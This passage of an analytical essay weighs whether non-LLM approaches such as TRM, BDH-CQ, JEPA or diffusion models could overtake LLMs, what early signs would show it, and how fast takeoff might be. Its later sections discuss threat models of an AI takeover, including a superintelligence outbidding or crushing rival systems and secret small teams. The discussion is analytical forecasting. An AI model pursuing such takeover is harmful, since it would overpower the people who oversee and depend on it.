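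On the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, TRM scored 44.6 and 7.8 per cent, ahead of HRM's 40.3 and 5.0. ARC Prize got 40 and 6.2 per cent when it repeated the work. Both results are higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37.0 and 4.9, which is surprising for a model that one researcher trained on four H100 chips. TRM was ahead of several well-known LLMs of 2025 but behind the best one, Grok 4, which scored 66.7 and 16.0 per cent in the table in *Less is More*.

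Independent tests showed that much of HRM's awkwardness had survived. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, took the version that ARC Prize had trained and changed one thing at a time:

| Version of TRM | Score on 400 public puzzles |
|---|---|
| As published | 40.00% |
| One attempt instead of a vote among 1,000 | 29.25% |
| Wrong or blank identification number | 0% |

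The vote picks the most common answer across 1,000 variants of each puzzle, made by swapping colours or rotating the grid. In a separate run, Roye-Azar and colleagues checked the answer after each recursion step. Accuracy was 38.25 per cent after the first step and 40.5 per cent after the last. On these puzzles, the trained model doesn't seem to reason very deeply, though recursion may have helped it learn.

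### How tiny is tiny?

The count of 7 million weights leaves something out. TRM stores a separate list of 512 numbers for every variant of every puzzle, and training adjusts those too. With 960 puzzles and about 1,000 variants of each, that could come to

960 × 1,000 × 512 ≈ 490 million numbers

or some 70 times the advertised size. A blogger who makes a similar complaint, mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, puts the extra at 100 million or more and says that this makes the model more like a lookup table. He also claims about the same score without any recursion.

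*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model with few weights can still need a lot of computation. At full length, TRM runs its two layers 336 times for each variant of a puzzle. Solving one puzzle by a vote among 1,000 variants therefore takes 672,000 passes through a layer, though each layer is very small.

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a small network in about three days on four H100s. Assuming a generous 10^15 operations a second for each H100, that is at most about 10^21 operations, roughly one five-hundred-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This is the best argument for taking small networks seriously, though it is weakened by the fact that Grok 4's training covered more than coloured grids.

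It is doubtful that TRM would improve with more compute. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers, the sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent, apparently because the larger network memorised its thousand training puzzles. More data might prevent this. The version that did best at sudoku scored zero on mazes, so no single design was best even across puzzles.

### The frontier moved

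ARC Prize's figures show how the comparison changed in little more than a year.

| System | When | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | not given |
| HRM | August 2025 | 32% | 2% | $1.48 and $1.68 |
| TRM | Late 2025 | 40% | 6.2% | $1.76 and $2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | not given | 37.6% | $2.20 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | 61.4% | $0.02 and $0.04 |
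| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | not given |

TRM's lead over most LLMs on ARC-AGI-2 lasted a couple of months at most. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 solved six times as many of the puzzles at nearly the same cost. By July, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), a cheap LLM scored more than twice as high as TRM on the older ARC puzzles at about a ninetieth of the cost.

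The costs in the table are not fully comparable. HRM's cost includes training, because the model trains and solves the puzzles in one run, while DeepSeek's cost per puzzle excludes training. The price is still what matters to someone with one batch of puzzles to solve. But the small networks look better than the table suggests if the question is which algorithm learns more from less.

The LLM scores aren't free of ARC-specific training either. While checking Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed the model referring to green as number 3, which is the correct ARC code, though the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or ARC. The model's training data must have contained plenty of ARC puzzles. ARC Prize suspects that this helps LLMs on both sets, but can't say by how much. Both kinds of system had trained on ARC puzzles, though the small networks had trained on nothing else.

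Researchers are still working on the small networks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about a dozen variants and analyses, which isn't surprising when an experiment takes a few days on four chips. Contestants have also combined the networks with large language models. Nvidia's NVARC team won the 2025 contest using a conventional model that kept training on each puzzle, along with components based on TRM. It scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that another entrant scored 6.67 per cent with only a TRM, pretrained on public puzzles for 48 hours and then retrained on the contest's own puzzles.

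### A thousandth of a dollar

The obvious fix is to have a small network read the examples, as a person does, instead of looking up a number. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-weight model from the company Pathway that does this. Its design is close to linear attention. The model updates a running memory as it reads each example pair, then works on the new grid internally for a number of steps before answering. Its weights stay fixed throughout, and its training included no examples from the puzzles used to test it.

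BDH-CQ solved 29.5 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, about the same as TRM without voting. It stands out for its cost, which Engdahl and colleagues calculate at $0.0007 a puzzle. The nearest LLM they compare it with, the smallest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 34.2 per cent at $0.04 a puzzle. OpenAI then cut its prices by 80 per cent, which reduced BDH-CQ's cost advantage from about 57 times to 11.

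Pathway's model has a real lead on cost per puzzle, a secondary measure, with some qualifications. Pathway counts only chip rental, while an API price also has to cover a company's other costs and its profit. Pathway's model was trained on large collections of ARC-style puzzles. The people who audited and confirmed its score also co-wrote the paper, and Pathway keeps the exact design secret. DeepSeek's model costs about 29 times as much per puzzle but solves three times as many, presumably including most of the hard ones.

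The tests of what BDH-CQ had learned are more revealing than the total. Engdahl and colleagues showed it examples of sorting two to four coloured bars by length, then gave it longer rows. It was nearly perfect with five bars, but with eight it got only one row right out of 24. In a further test, adding a single example with eight bars raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24. So it can learn a rule from a few examples, but it doesn't always apply that rule to longer rows.

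### Predicting without the pixels

Yann LeCun's preferred alternative isn't competing on these puzzles. He thinks that AI should learn how the world works mainly by watching it, and that predicting every pixel of a video is a waste of effort, since nobody needs to know where each leaf will blow. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. An encoder E turns the visible part of a scene, x, and the hidden part, y, into lists of numbers, and a predictor P learns to get from one to the other:

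error = distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

The problem is that an encoder that gave everything the same summary would make no errors. Developers often prevent this by producing the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training can't adjust directly.

The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released in 2025. It has about a billion weights and learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with four minutes for a system that had to generate video.

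That lead is over video generators, not LLMs. V-JEPA 2 can't be compared with LLMs on language, mathematics or programming because it doesn't do them. To have it answer questions about videos, the Meta team connected it to an LLM, so here too the challenger became a component. Other companies have built robot controllers on top of LLMs, so LLMs are competing in robotics as well.

LeCun's case depends partly on LLMs being unable to form a model of a world they haven't read about. ARC-AGI-3 tests something like this on a small scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that managed its memory better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra built compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games and needed fewer moves than the human baseline. Grid games are much more orderly than physical settings such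 as kitchens, so the result doesn't refute LeCun, but it makes it hard to maintain that LLMs can never model a world they haven't read about.

### Learning after release

An LLM's weights normally don't change after release. The model can use information given in a conversation, but it loses that information when the conversation ends. A system that kept learning during use would be closer to what Byrnes has in mind, and this continued learning is the change that would most clearly count as a new paradigm.

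The published models are small. Researchers at Google have described two designs, Titans and Hope, in which part of the network adjusts its own weights as it reads, making larger changes when the text is surprising. They tested versions with at most about 1.3 billion weights against transformers of similar size, and reported better results on language and on finding facts in long texts. These results are encouraging at equal scale, but they don't show how either design compares with any LLM that people use.

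A cruder version already works in contests. ARC Prize credits the best scores of both 2024 and 2025 partly to training the model further on each new puzzle's examples. In the May 2025 table, the 2024 winner scored 56.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, three points more than o3. But most of these models were ordinary language models, the training lasted only for the contest, and each puzzle came with examples whose answers were known. Someone learning a new job rarely has such examples. Nobody in this group has shown a model that accumulates useful experience over months without losing what it already knew.

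### Who leads at what

| Challenger | Scale of the tests | Leads on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-attention hybrids | Released products | Memory, speed on long texts | Absorbed |
| Diffusion language models | Released products | Speed | Less than a year behind on ARC-AGI-2 |
| HRM and TRM | 7 to 27 million weights, plus puzzle codes | Training compute | Behind on accuracy and cost, with parts reused |
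| BDH-CQ | 150 million weights | Cost per puzzle | Far behind on accuracy |
| JEPA | About 1 billion weights | Planning speed against video generators | Hardly comparable |
| Self-updating networks | About 1.3 billion weights | Results at equal size | Untested against the frontier |

No challenger in the table beats the best LLMs on a task that many people pay for. The two that come closest are the two most like an LLM, and the only ones tested at a comparable size. I'd expect that from the hardware lottery and inheritance, but it means we can't tell from the table whether a challenger is a bad idea or one that nobody has scaled up. In a similar table from 2017, the LSTM would have looked competitive if all the transformers had been tiny.

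### Money for the next idea

Some investors are funding challengers before they have results. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet and translation papers, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company raised $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in 2025. LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026 to develop world models. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, raised a similar amount for Ineffable Intelligence. He plans to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text, much as AlphaZero did.

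These are plans, and none of the three companies has a model among those ARC Prize listed between early October and late November 2026. By contrast, Pathway, Inception and HRM's developer, Sapient, have all put forward something outsiders could measure. The founders' earlier work is excellent evidence that they can do research, but it provides little evidence of how good their new systems are.

The money matters all the same, because it bears on Yudkowsky's worry that nobody will pay for an unimpressive prototype. At the 2025 price given earlier, $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 operations, a billion dollars would buy

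5,000 × 3 × 10^23 = 1.5 × 10^27 operations

or three times the estimate for Grok 4. No company would spend everything on one training run, but a founder with a good enough reputation can apparently get access to frontier-scale hardware before having anything to sell.

A challenger may not have to sell anything for a while. Safe Superintelligence originally planned to make superintelligence its first product and release nothing before it. Byrnes expects this kind of development without earlier releases, and the continuity argument depends on it not happening. But in a late 2025 interview, Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what was coming.

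## What early signs would show that a challenger was about to overtake?

Sutskever, LeCun and Silver raised billions before they had anything to sell, so the money mainly shows that investors trust them. Better evidence would be a result that a method would be very unlikely to produce unless it was going to overtake LLMs. Other results are easily mistaken for this kind of evidence. HRM's puzzle scores, for example, looked like it until ARC Prize's audit found that the brain-inspired design contributed little to them.

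The table ranks seven possible signs by how much each would prove, with the strongest first.

| Sign | What it would show | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A steeper scaling law over several orders of magnitude | The method gains on LLMs as compute grows | Badly tuned small models |
| Equal results from far less data | It learns more from each example | It uses much more compute instead |
| Success on tasks it wasn't designed for | Its ability is general | The tasks resemble its training |
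| Independent replication with a well-tuned baseline | The result is real | The advantage disappears in larger models |
| Adoption inside a leading laboratory | People with private test results think it is worth using | The laboratory adopts one part, or changes its mind |
| Movement of researchers and money | Informed people expect it to work | Investors are backing a reputation |
| A sudden end to publication | Somebody thinks the results are valuable | Ordinary commercial secrecy |

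Replication comes fourth because it shows only that a claim is true, and the claim may be minor. But the first three signs are weak evidence until somebody outside the original team has reproduced the results behind them.

### Where two curves cross

A steeper scaling law is the best sign because it can reveal a future winner while it is still behind. Leave aside the floor, so that each method's scaling law in training compute C is just

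error = A × C^(−α)

The challenger's A is three times the incumbent's, so it starts out worse, but its α is larger by 0.02. The two errors are equal when

C = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(α₂ − α₁)) = 3^(1/0.02) = 3^50 ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

A difference of 0.02 is realistic, since Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.022 between LSTMs and early transformers. In an experiment with 10^18 operations, which a university can easily afford, the challenger's error would still be 31 per cent higher than the incumbent's. Its steeper slope would be the only early sign that it was going to overtake.

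Suppose the difference in α is uncertain by 0.005 either way. In the middle column of the table, the ratio of the two starting heights is fixed at exactly three.

| Difference in α | Crossing if the ratio of A stays at 3 | Crossing if the errors at 10^18 operations stay as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^22 |
| 0.020 | 7 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 0.015 | 6 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^25 |

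In the middle column, the earliest crossing occurs at about half the compute of the large transformer of 2017, and the latest at more than 100,000 times the compute estimated for Grok 4. Researchers would have to know the difference in slope to within about 0.0008 to predict the compute at the crossing to within a factor of ten.

That column is somewhat too pessimistic. A is the error a method would have after a single operation, which nobody measures. Experiments measure the curves at larger sizes, so a mistake in estimating the slope is partly cancelled by a mistake in estimating A. The last column allows for this by fixing both methods' errors at their measured values for 10^18 operations. The crossing then varies by a factor of about 1,300, which is still four and a half years of growth if training compute rises fivefold a year.

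A small experiment can therefore give good evidence about which method is gaining, but it can't show when the challenger will overtake. Testing larger models helps. If the challenger's disadvantage falls from 31 per cent at 10^18 operations to about 14 per cent at 10^21, as the example predicts, the remaining extrapolation is much shorter.

### The floor matters too

The example ignored the floor, which is hard to measure with small models because their error is still far above it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the floor by comparing two versions of the transformer. The original, "post-norm", rescales the signals after each layer's main computation, while "pre-norm", which later became standard, rescales them before it. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

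Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million weights and checked them on models with 134 million. Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the whole range. But when each design had its own floor, the fitted curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some larger size. When both designs had the same floor, pre-norm stayed ahead.

The experiments covered about a thousandfold range of compute and used roughly as much compute in total as training five models with a billion weights each. Even so, the forecast of which approach would eventually win depended on an assumption. Lourie and colleagues recommend trusting the curves most near the sizes that researchers have tested. Their own small-scale laws predicted well for models up to about ten times larger. Beyond that, estimates from different samples of the same kind of model varied widely.

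### Small models need the most tuning

A scaling law can also be wrong because nobody found good settings for the models. Before training, developers choose hyperparameters, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of these settings at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but its predictions were poor, and they became accurate only with 256.

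The share of setting combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent in models with 4 million weights to 28.1 per cent in models with 134 million. Inventors of new methods usually start with small models, where a poor choice of settings hurts results most. Poor settings can make a good challenger look hopeless at that stage, while a mediocre one can look impressive if its inventors tune it carefully but don't tune the incumbent as well.

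The second mistake has misled people about optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's weights. Inventors of new optimisers have claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers, including AdamW. The best kind, which includes Muon, was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. That is much less than the factor of two that one of Byrnes's critics credited to Muon. The advantage also shrank as the models grew, which is the opposite of the sign to look for.

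### Rankings that changed with size

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared about ten designs at a range of sizes, which few researchers had done before. It covered more than 100 models, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. The best design often changed with size. The table shows scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, for the ordinary transformer and two variants: the Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, and the "mixture of softmaxes", which changes how the model calculates the probabilities of the next word.

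| Model size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer | Mixture of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 73.9 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Extra large | 81.5 | 78.3 | 81.4 |

Somebody who tested only the small models would have picked one of the variants. But at the largest size, the ordinary transformer led the Evolved Transformer by more than three points. The mixture of softmaxes was ahead at two of the four sizes and nearly tied at the other two, but at the largest size it used about 1.8 times as much computation as the ordinary transformer.

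Of all the designs, the ordinary transformer also improved fastest with compute. Performer, an early form of linear attention, improved particularly slowly. Its prediction error fell by only about 3 per cent between the base and large sizes, while the ordinary transformer's fell by about 8 per cent. So in most of the crossings that Tay and colleagues found, challengers that started level or slightly ahead fell behind the incumbent as they grew.

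This suggests that a challenger with a steeper slope is rare. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reached a similar conclusion from historical results. A version of its statistical model that attributed all progress to changing slopes predicted new results about as badly as one that assumed no progress. Gundlach and colleagues later credited most of the efficiency gains to the transformer's steeper slope. The findings conflict, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, one rare change of slope mattered more than all the ordinary improvements combined, which is a good reason to take a well-measured steeper slope seriously.

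### Improvements that didn't transfer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt several dozen proposed improvements to the transformer in one shared codebase. Most of them didn't help much. The ones that did were mostly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas whose inventors had used that codebase. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the versions were correct.

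The models in that study had about 223 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 other modifications and models of 1.2 billion weights. Even if all 19 were useless, there would be about a 62 per cent chance that at least one would appear to work at the usual 5 per cent threshold. After a correction for this, only two modifications were significantly better than the baseline.

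They then trained some of the modified models again with 3 billion weights. One of the two winners failed to train in each of three attempts. The other, Softpick, still beat the baseline but dropped from first place to sixth. All seven promising modifications that finished training stayed ahead of the baseline, and both of the known failures that finished stayed behind. The medium-sized test was therefore a good guide to whether a change would help, but not to which change would help most.

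A serious objection to this kind of test is that it may underrate a new paradigm that needs special tuning. Narang and Zhao and their colleagues gave every modification the same hyperparameters, reasoning that a useful improvement should work without special treatment. Narang's group did try 25 hyperparameter combinations for one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and none matched the ordinary transformer. But Lourie and colleagues needed far more than 25 combinations for their smallest models, and Wen and colleagues consider it unfair to give one method settings chosen for another. The original post-norm transformer was delicate to train, so a test that allowed no special tuning might have underrated the design that went on to dominate the field.

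A fair replication would tune the challenger and the incumbent equally hard and measure more than prediction error. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the softmax in attention with a simpler function made prediction error only 2.4 per cent worse but lowered average test accuracy by 16 percentage points. Lourie and colleagues, however, found that pre-norm and post-norm models with equal prediction error had similar ability. The more a challenger differs from a transformer, the less safe it is to assume that equal prediction error means similar ability.

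### Learning more from less

One early sign would be a method that needs far less data than the incumbent. AI companies can buy more chips, but they can't buy much more good human writing than they already have, so the incumbent couldn't easily match that advantage. Diffusion language models already show a version of this sign.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary left-to-right models on small collections of text, which the models read many times. Rereading becomes less useful each time. If U is the amount of different text and E the number of readings, the whole is worth about as much as

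U × (1 + R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R)))

of fresh text, where R describes how slowly rereading loses its value. R was about 15 for ordinary models and about 500 for diffusion models. By this formula, 100 readings of the same text are worth about 16 times the original text to an ordinary model and about 91 times to a diffusion model. The likely reason is that a diffusion model has to fill in different blanks at each reading, so it gets a new exercise from the same sentence.

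The diffusion models were behind at first and overtook only when they had enough compute to train on the same text many times. Earlier studies, which trained models on each text once, had found that diffusion needed up to 16 times as much compute. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar crossing in models that were each trained on 96 billion tokens in total. Diffusion overtook when only half a billion of those tokens were unique. With more unique tokens the crossing came later, and above about 1.5 billion it didn't happen during the experiment.

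Leading LLMs learn from trillions of tokens, so these results don't predict that diffusion will overtake them in general. They are more relevant to robot logs or clinical records, where data is scarce. More than a year after the results appeared, the best LLMs still lead. A method that was more data-efficient without needing extra compute would be a much stronger sign.

### Tasks nobody prepared it for

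A person can usually learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a brain-like AI to do the same. Researchers could test for this ability by giving a system a machine, game or profession that its developers never considered and seeing how quickly it learns. HRM would fail because it needs retraining for every new batch of puzzles.

The test has to allow time for learning. Byrnes points out that a system that learns continuously might not understand something during a test, then work it out later. A one-hour exam would show what such a system already knew but little of what it could do after a month in a job, so its rate of improvement would be more informative than its first score.

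### Laboratories, money and silence

If a leading laboratory trains its main model with the new method, its researchers have probably seen good results that they haven't published, because they can test a challenger at sizes nobody else can afford. But companies often adopt only part of a method, as they did with linear attention, and MiniMax's return to full attention shows they can change their minds within months. Outsiders also tend to learn about the decision only when the model comes out, which leaves them little warning.

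Researchers changing jobs can be an earlier sign. The sign would be strongest if many people who had seen private results at several laboratories left to work on the same unfashionable method. These moves could be hard to recognize, though. Byrnes complains that researchers who want to replace LLMs often present their work as making AI more "robust", "controllable" or "interpretable", so it can pass for safety research.

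A sudden stop in publication can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. The same inference is harder in AI because companies already keep most of their methods secret for commercial reasons. It would work best in a small field whose members had always published openly. If several groups working on learning in the cortex stopped publishing within the same few months, that would deserve attention, though they might only have signed contracts with the same company.

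### If the method looks irrelevant, or stays secret

If Byrnes's forecast is right, watching data centres, investors and products would reveal almost nothing, because the decisive method would look irrelevant until the last two years before superintelligence, need little compute and never go on sale.

The table shows which signs would still be useful if he is right that the method will look irrelevant, and which would still be useful if its developers keep it secret. The warning times are rough judgements.

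| Sign | Method looks irrelevant until late | Method is secret | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper scaling law | Survives if somebody measures it | Lost | Years, or weeks if a large company acts at once |
| Far less data | Survives in small experiments | Lost | Years, with many false alarms |
| Unplanned tasks | Appears late | Lost unless outsiders can use it | Two years at most |
| Independent replication | Survives if anybody bothers | Lost | Months less than the original result |
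| Adoption by a laboratory | Appears late or never | Lost until release | Months |
| Researchers and money | Mostly lost | Partly survives | Months to years |
| End of publication | Hard to notice | Survives if the developers used to publish | Months |

A steeper scaling curve and a need for less data are the two signs easiest to detect while a challenger still seems irrelevant, because researchers can measure both in a system that does nothing useful. But someone has to measure them, and few people draw scaling curves for toy simulations, which Byrnes says are all that today's theories of the cortex have produced. His method might also have no score comparable to an LLM's error at predicting text. Researchers could still measure how its results on a simple task improved with compute, and compare that with an LLM-style network trained on the same task.

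As another exception to his forecast, Byrnes allows that an early version might earn money in a field such as robotics. That makes robotics a sensible place to look for a general learner, since LLMs leave more room for a challenger there than in writing or programming. Observers could easily dismiss an unusually good robot controller as a narrow product, so it would be useful to test whether the same system could learn something unrelated.

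Even a clear slope gives less warning than it once did. In the crossing example, moving from 10^18 operations to 7 × 10^23 would take more than eight years if the challenger's compute grew fivefold a year. But a cluster able to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days could in theory do the crossing run in under four hours. The remaining delay would come from writing the software, finding settings that work at large scale and persuading somebody to try.

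Secrecy is harder to overcome. A company with hundreds of employees would probably leave some trace in its hiring or chip purchases, or its researchers might suddenly stop publishing. But Byrnes's upper estimate is only fifteen people working for two years, and a team that small might leave no trace. None of the signs in the table would reliably reveal such a team if it had never published much and didn't need investors.

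Publishing early results would also help rivals, who could learn which method to copy from the same scaling curve that warned governments, and get working code from a replication. If Byrnes is right about how much compute the method needs, a great many groups could afford to use it. He concludes that researchers should work out how to control and test such a system while it still looks irrelevant, because it may be too late to start once the signs are convincing.

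## Would the starting point decide whether takeoff is sudden?

How much time people would have once the signs are convincing depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. How fast the challenger improves after it enters can easily affect that speed more than its starting point does, though a sudden takeoff seems more likely if it enters far above the frontier than if it enters below.

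### Four combinations

In the toy model, the incumbent scores 100 and gains 10 points a year. Suppose that 150 points is roughly human ability and 250 is far beyond it. A challenger enters at either 80 or 190, then gains either 15 or 100 points a year. In all four cases it leads by the time it passes 150, so

takeoff time = (250 − the higher of 150 and its entry score) / its yearly gain

| | Gains 15 points a year | Gains 100 points a year |
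|---|---|---|
| Enters behind, at 80 | Overtakes after 4 years, takeoff lasts 6.7 years | Overtakes after 12 weeks, takeoff lasts 1 year |
| Enters ahead, at 190 | Frontier jumps 90 points, takeoff lasts 4 years | Frontier jumps 90 points, takeoff lasts 7 months |

Starting 110 points higher shortens the slow challenger's takeoff by less than three years and the fast challenger's by about five months. A slow challenger would have to start at 235 to match the one-year takeoff of the fast challenger that started behind. The starting point decides whether takeoff is sudden only if it is so high that hardly any of the range remains.

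The two middle cases would also feel different to people living through them. If the challenger starts ahead and improves slowly, people are shocked the day it appears and then have four years to adjust. If it starts behind and improves quickly, they can watch it for about eight months before it reaches human ability, but a year later it is far beyond them.

Earlier technologies fit all four descriptions. LEDs started behind and stayed behind for decades. Neural translation also started behind but overtook the incumbent within about two years. The transformer started slightly ahead in translation, and scores then rose no faster than before. The ceramic superconductors started ahead and kept extending their lead.

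A challenger that improved slowly at first could speed up once it was able to do AI research. Many people who expect a sudden takeoff from LLMs rely on this speedup. In Bostrom's terms, they think AI is hard to improve but that an enormous AI workforce will improve it anyway. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the right method would be easy to improve, so takeoff would be sharp even with an ordinary number of researchers. He thinks that by the time such a system was excellent at AI research, it would be excellent at everything else too, and self-improvement would only shorten an already short takeoff.

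### Twice as fast, or eight times?

Ruthenis expects one innovation, probably in the 2030s, to lead to an AI takeover within a year. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, questioned this in a comment on *A Bear Case*. He supposed that AI made little progress until the innovation came in 2033, eight years after he was writing. The following year would have to produce roughly as much progress as people would otherwise expect from all eight, so the rate would have to rise about eightfold.

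For comparison, he looked at Epoch AI's graph of language models' prediction error. Progress after 2016 was less than twice as steep as a line through the best LSTMs up to that year. He therefore thought it more likely that a moderately different design would appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029, and then make AI improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

The eightfold figure is one case of a more general formula:

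required speed-up = (D − J) / T

where D is the distance to takeover in years of ordinary progress, J is the challenger's initial jump in the same unit, and T is the number of years allowed. Kwa's case has D = 8, J = 0 and T = 1. If a new method only doubled the rate, it would need an initial jump of six years to produce a takeover within one. If takeoff took two years, Byrnes's upper estimate, a fourfold speed-up would be enough without any jump.

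The weakest assumption is the value of D, because nobody knows how far today's AI is from being able to take over. If LLMs kept improving and by 2033 were only two years of ordinary progress away from that ability, doubling the rate of progress would be enough. The eight-year figure makes sense only as a reply to someone like Ruthenis, who expects LLMs to cover little of the distance.

The historical factor of two isn't very firm either. Kwa himself warned that the change in slope might come from a switch between measurement methods. Reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as others on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but that is still far from eightfold.

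A trend over time also reflects both the algorithm and the money spent on it. Kwa says transformers made better use of computing power that was already growing exponentially, which encouraged people to buy more. If the computers had already existed, some of that steeper slope would have been a jump. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the transformer's gain at 7.2 times (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. This is an average over many models, mostly small by today's standards, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain grows with scale.

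Kwa gave even odds that another big architectural innovation would change the slope without causing a jump. He expects most progress to come from many small improvements. His example is a public contest to train a small language model quickly, where 21 innovations cut the training time by a factor of 15, an average speedup of only about 14 per cent each.

Ruthenis declined to argue about the speed of takeoff because he trusts direct reasoning about AI more than comparisons with past technologies. Kwa's estimate is a good reason not to treat a one-year takeover as the default, but it can't rule one out as long as D is a guess.

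### What a long wait does to the leap

Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025. A long wait would give companies time to buy more chips, which would make the new paradigm more powerful when it arrived. It would also give LLMs time to improve, so the new paradigm would add less to what they could already do.

Greenblatt's estimates allow a rough comparison of the two effects. He thinks LLMs gain about one standard deviation of human ability for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He equates two years of AI progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase, or 20-fold per year. At that rate, LLMs would gain about 1.3 standard deviations a year.

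An undiscovered method gains only from the growing stock of hardware. If training compute rises fivefold a year, that is 0.7 of a tenfold step, so

yearly change in the leap = 0.7 × s − 1.3

where s is the number of standard deviations the new method gains per tenfold increase in compute.

| s | Where the value comes from | Change in the leap for each year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's estimate for AI near the top of the human range | −0.5 |
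| 2 | AlphaZero, low estimate | +0.1 |
| 4 | AlphaZero, high estimate | +1.5 |

On these figures, waiting makes the leap larger only if the new method turns compute into ability almost twice as well as LLMs do. But if LLMs stop improving while companies keep buying chips, the 1.3 disappears and every year of waiting adds to the leap. Byrnes expects that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, so it makes sense that he worries mainly about the hardware. He expects enough chips to exist by the time the new paradigm arrives to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

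The fivefold growth can't continue indefinitely. One commenter under *A Bear Case* expects spending to stop driving growth around 2030, after which compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. A discovery in 2045 might then benefit from much less extra hardware than the formula implies. Greenblatt also doubts that the formula's unit, effective compute, means much where current methods have limits that no amount of it would remove.

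### Could a prepared world absorb it?

LLMs would also spread during a long wait. They could take up profitable opportunities, raise the price of chips and help people fix security holes. Christiano hopes well-behaved AI systems will thereby use up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that a dangerous AI could use to grow explosively.

Byrnes answers that the amount of free energy available depends on the ability of whoever is looking for it. A market or computer network that offers nothing more to people or mediocre AIs might still offer a superintelligence a great deal. He concludes that even if mediocre AGIs had been running on chips all over the world for five years, the first superintelligence could still outbid or crush them all. He draws the same conclusion for progress in three or five steps, because at least one step would release enough free energy to overwhelm everything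 before it.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the steps. Suppose a superintelligence is a thousand times as productive as a person. Three equal steps would multiply productivity by ten each time, five steps by about four, and ten steps by about two. A group ten times as productive as its rivals might well overpower them, but a group twice as productive probably couldn't if its rivals owned most of the chips. Byrnes agrees that enough gradualism would change the outcome, but he doesn't find that much plausible.

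Some preparations work even against a more capable opponent. However clever an AI is, it can't hack into a disconnected chip. But people would have to take such precautions before they had seen the danger, and Byrnes's two years would leave them little time to start.

### Learning on the job, by degrees

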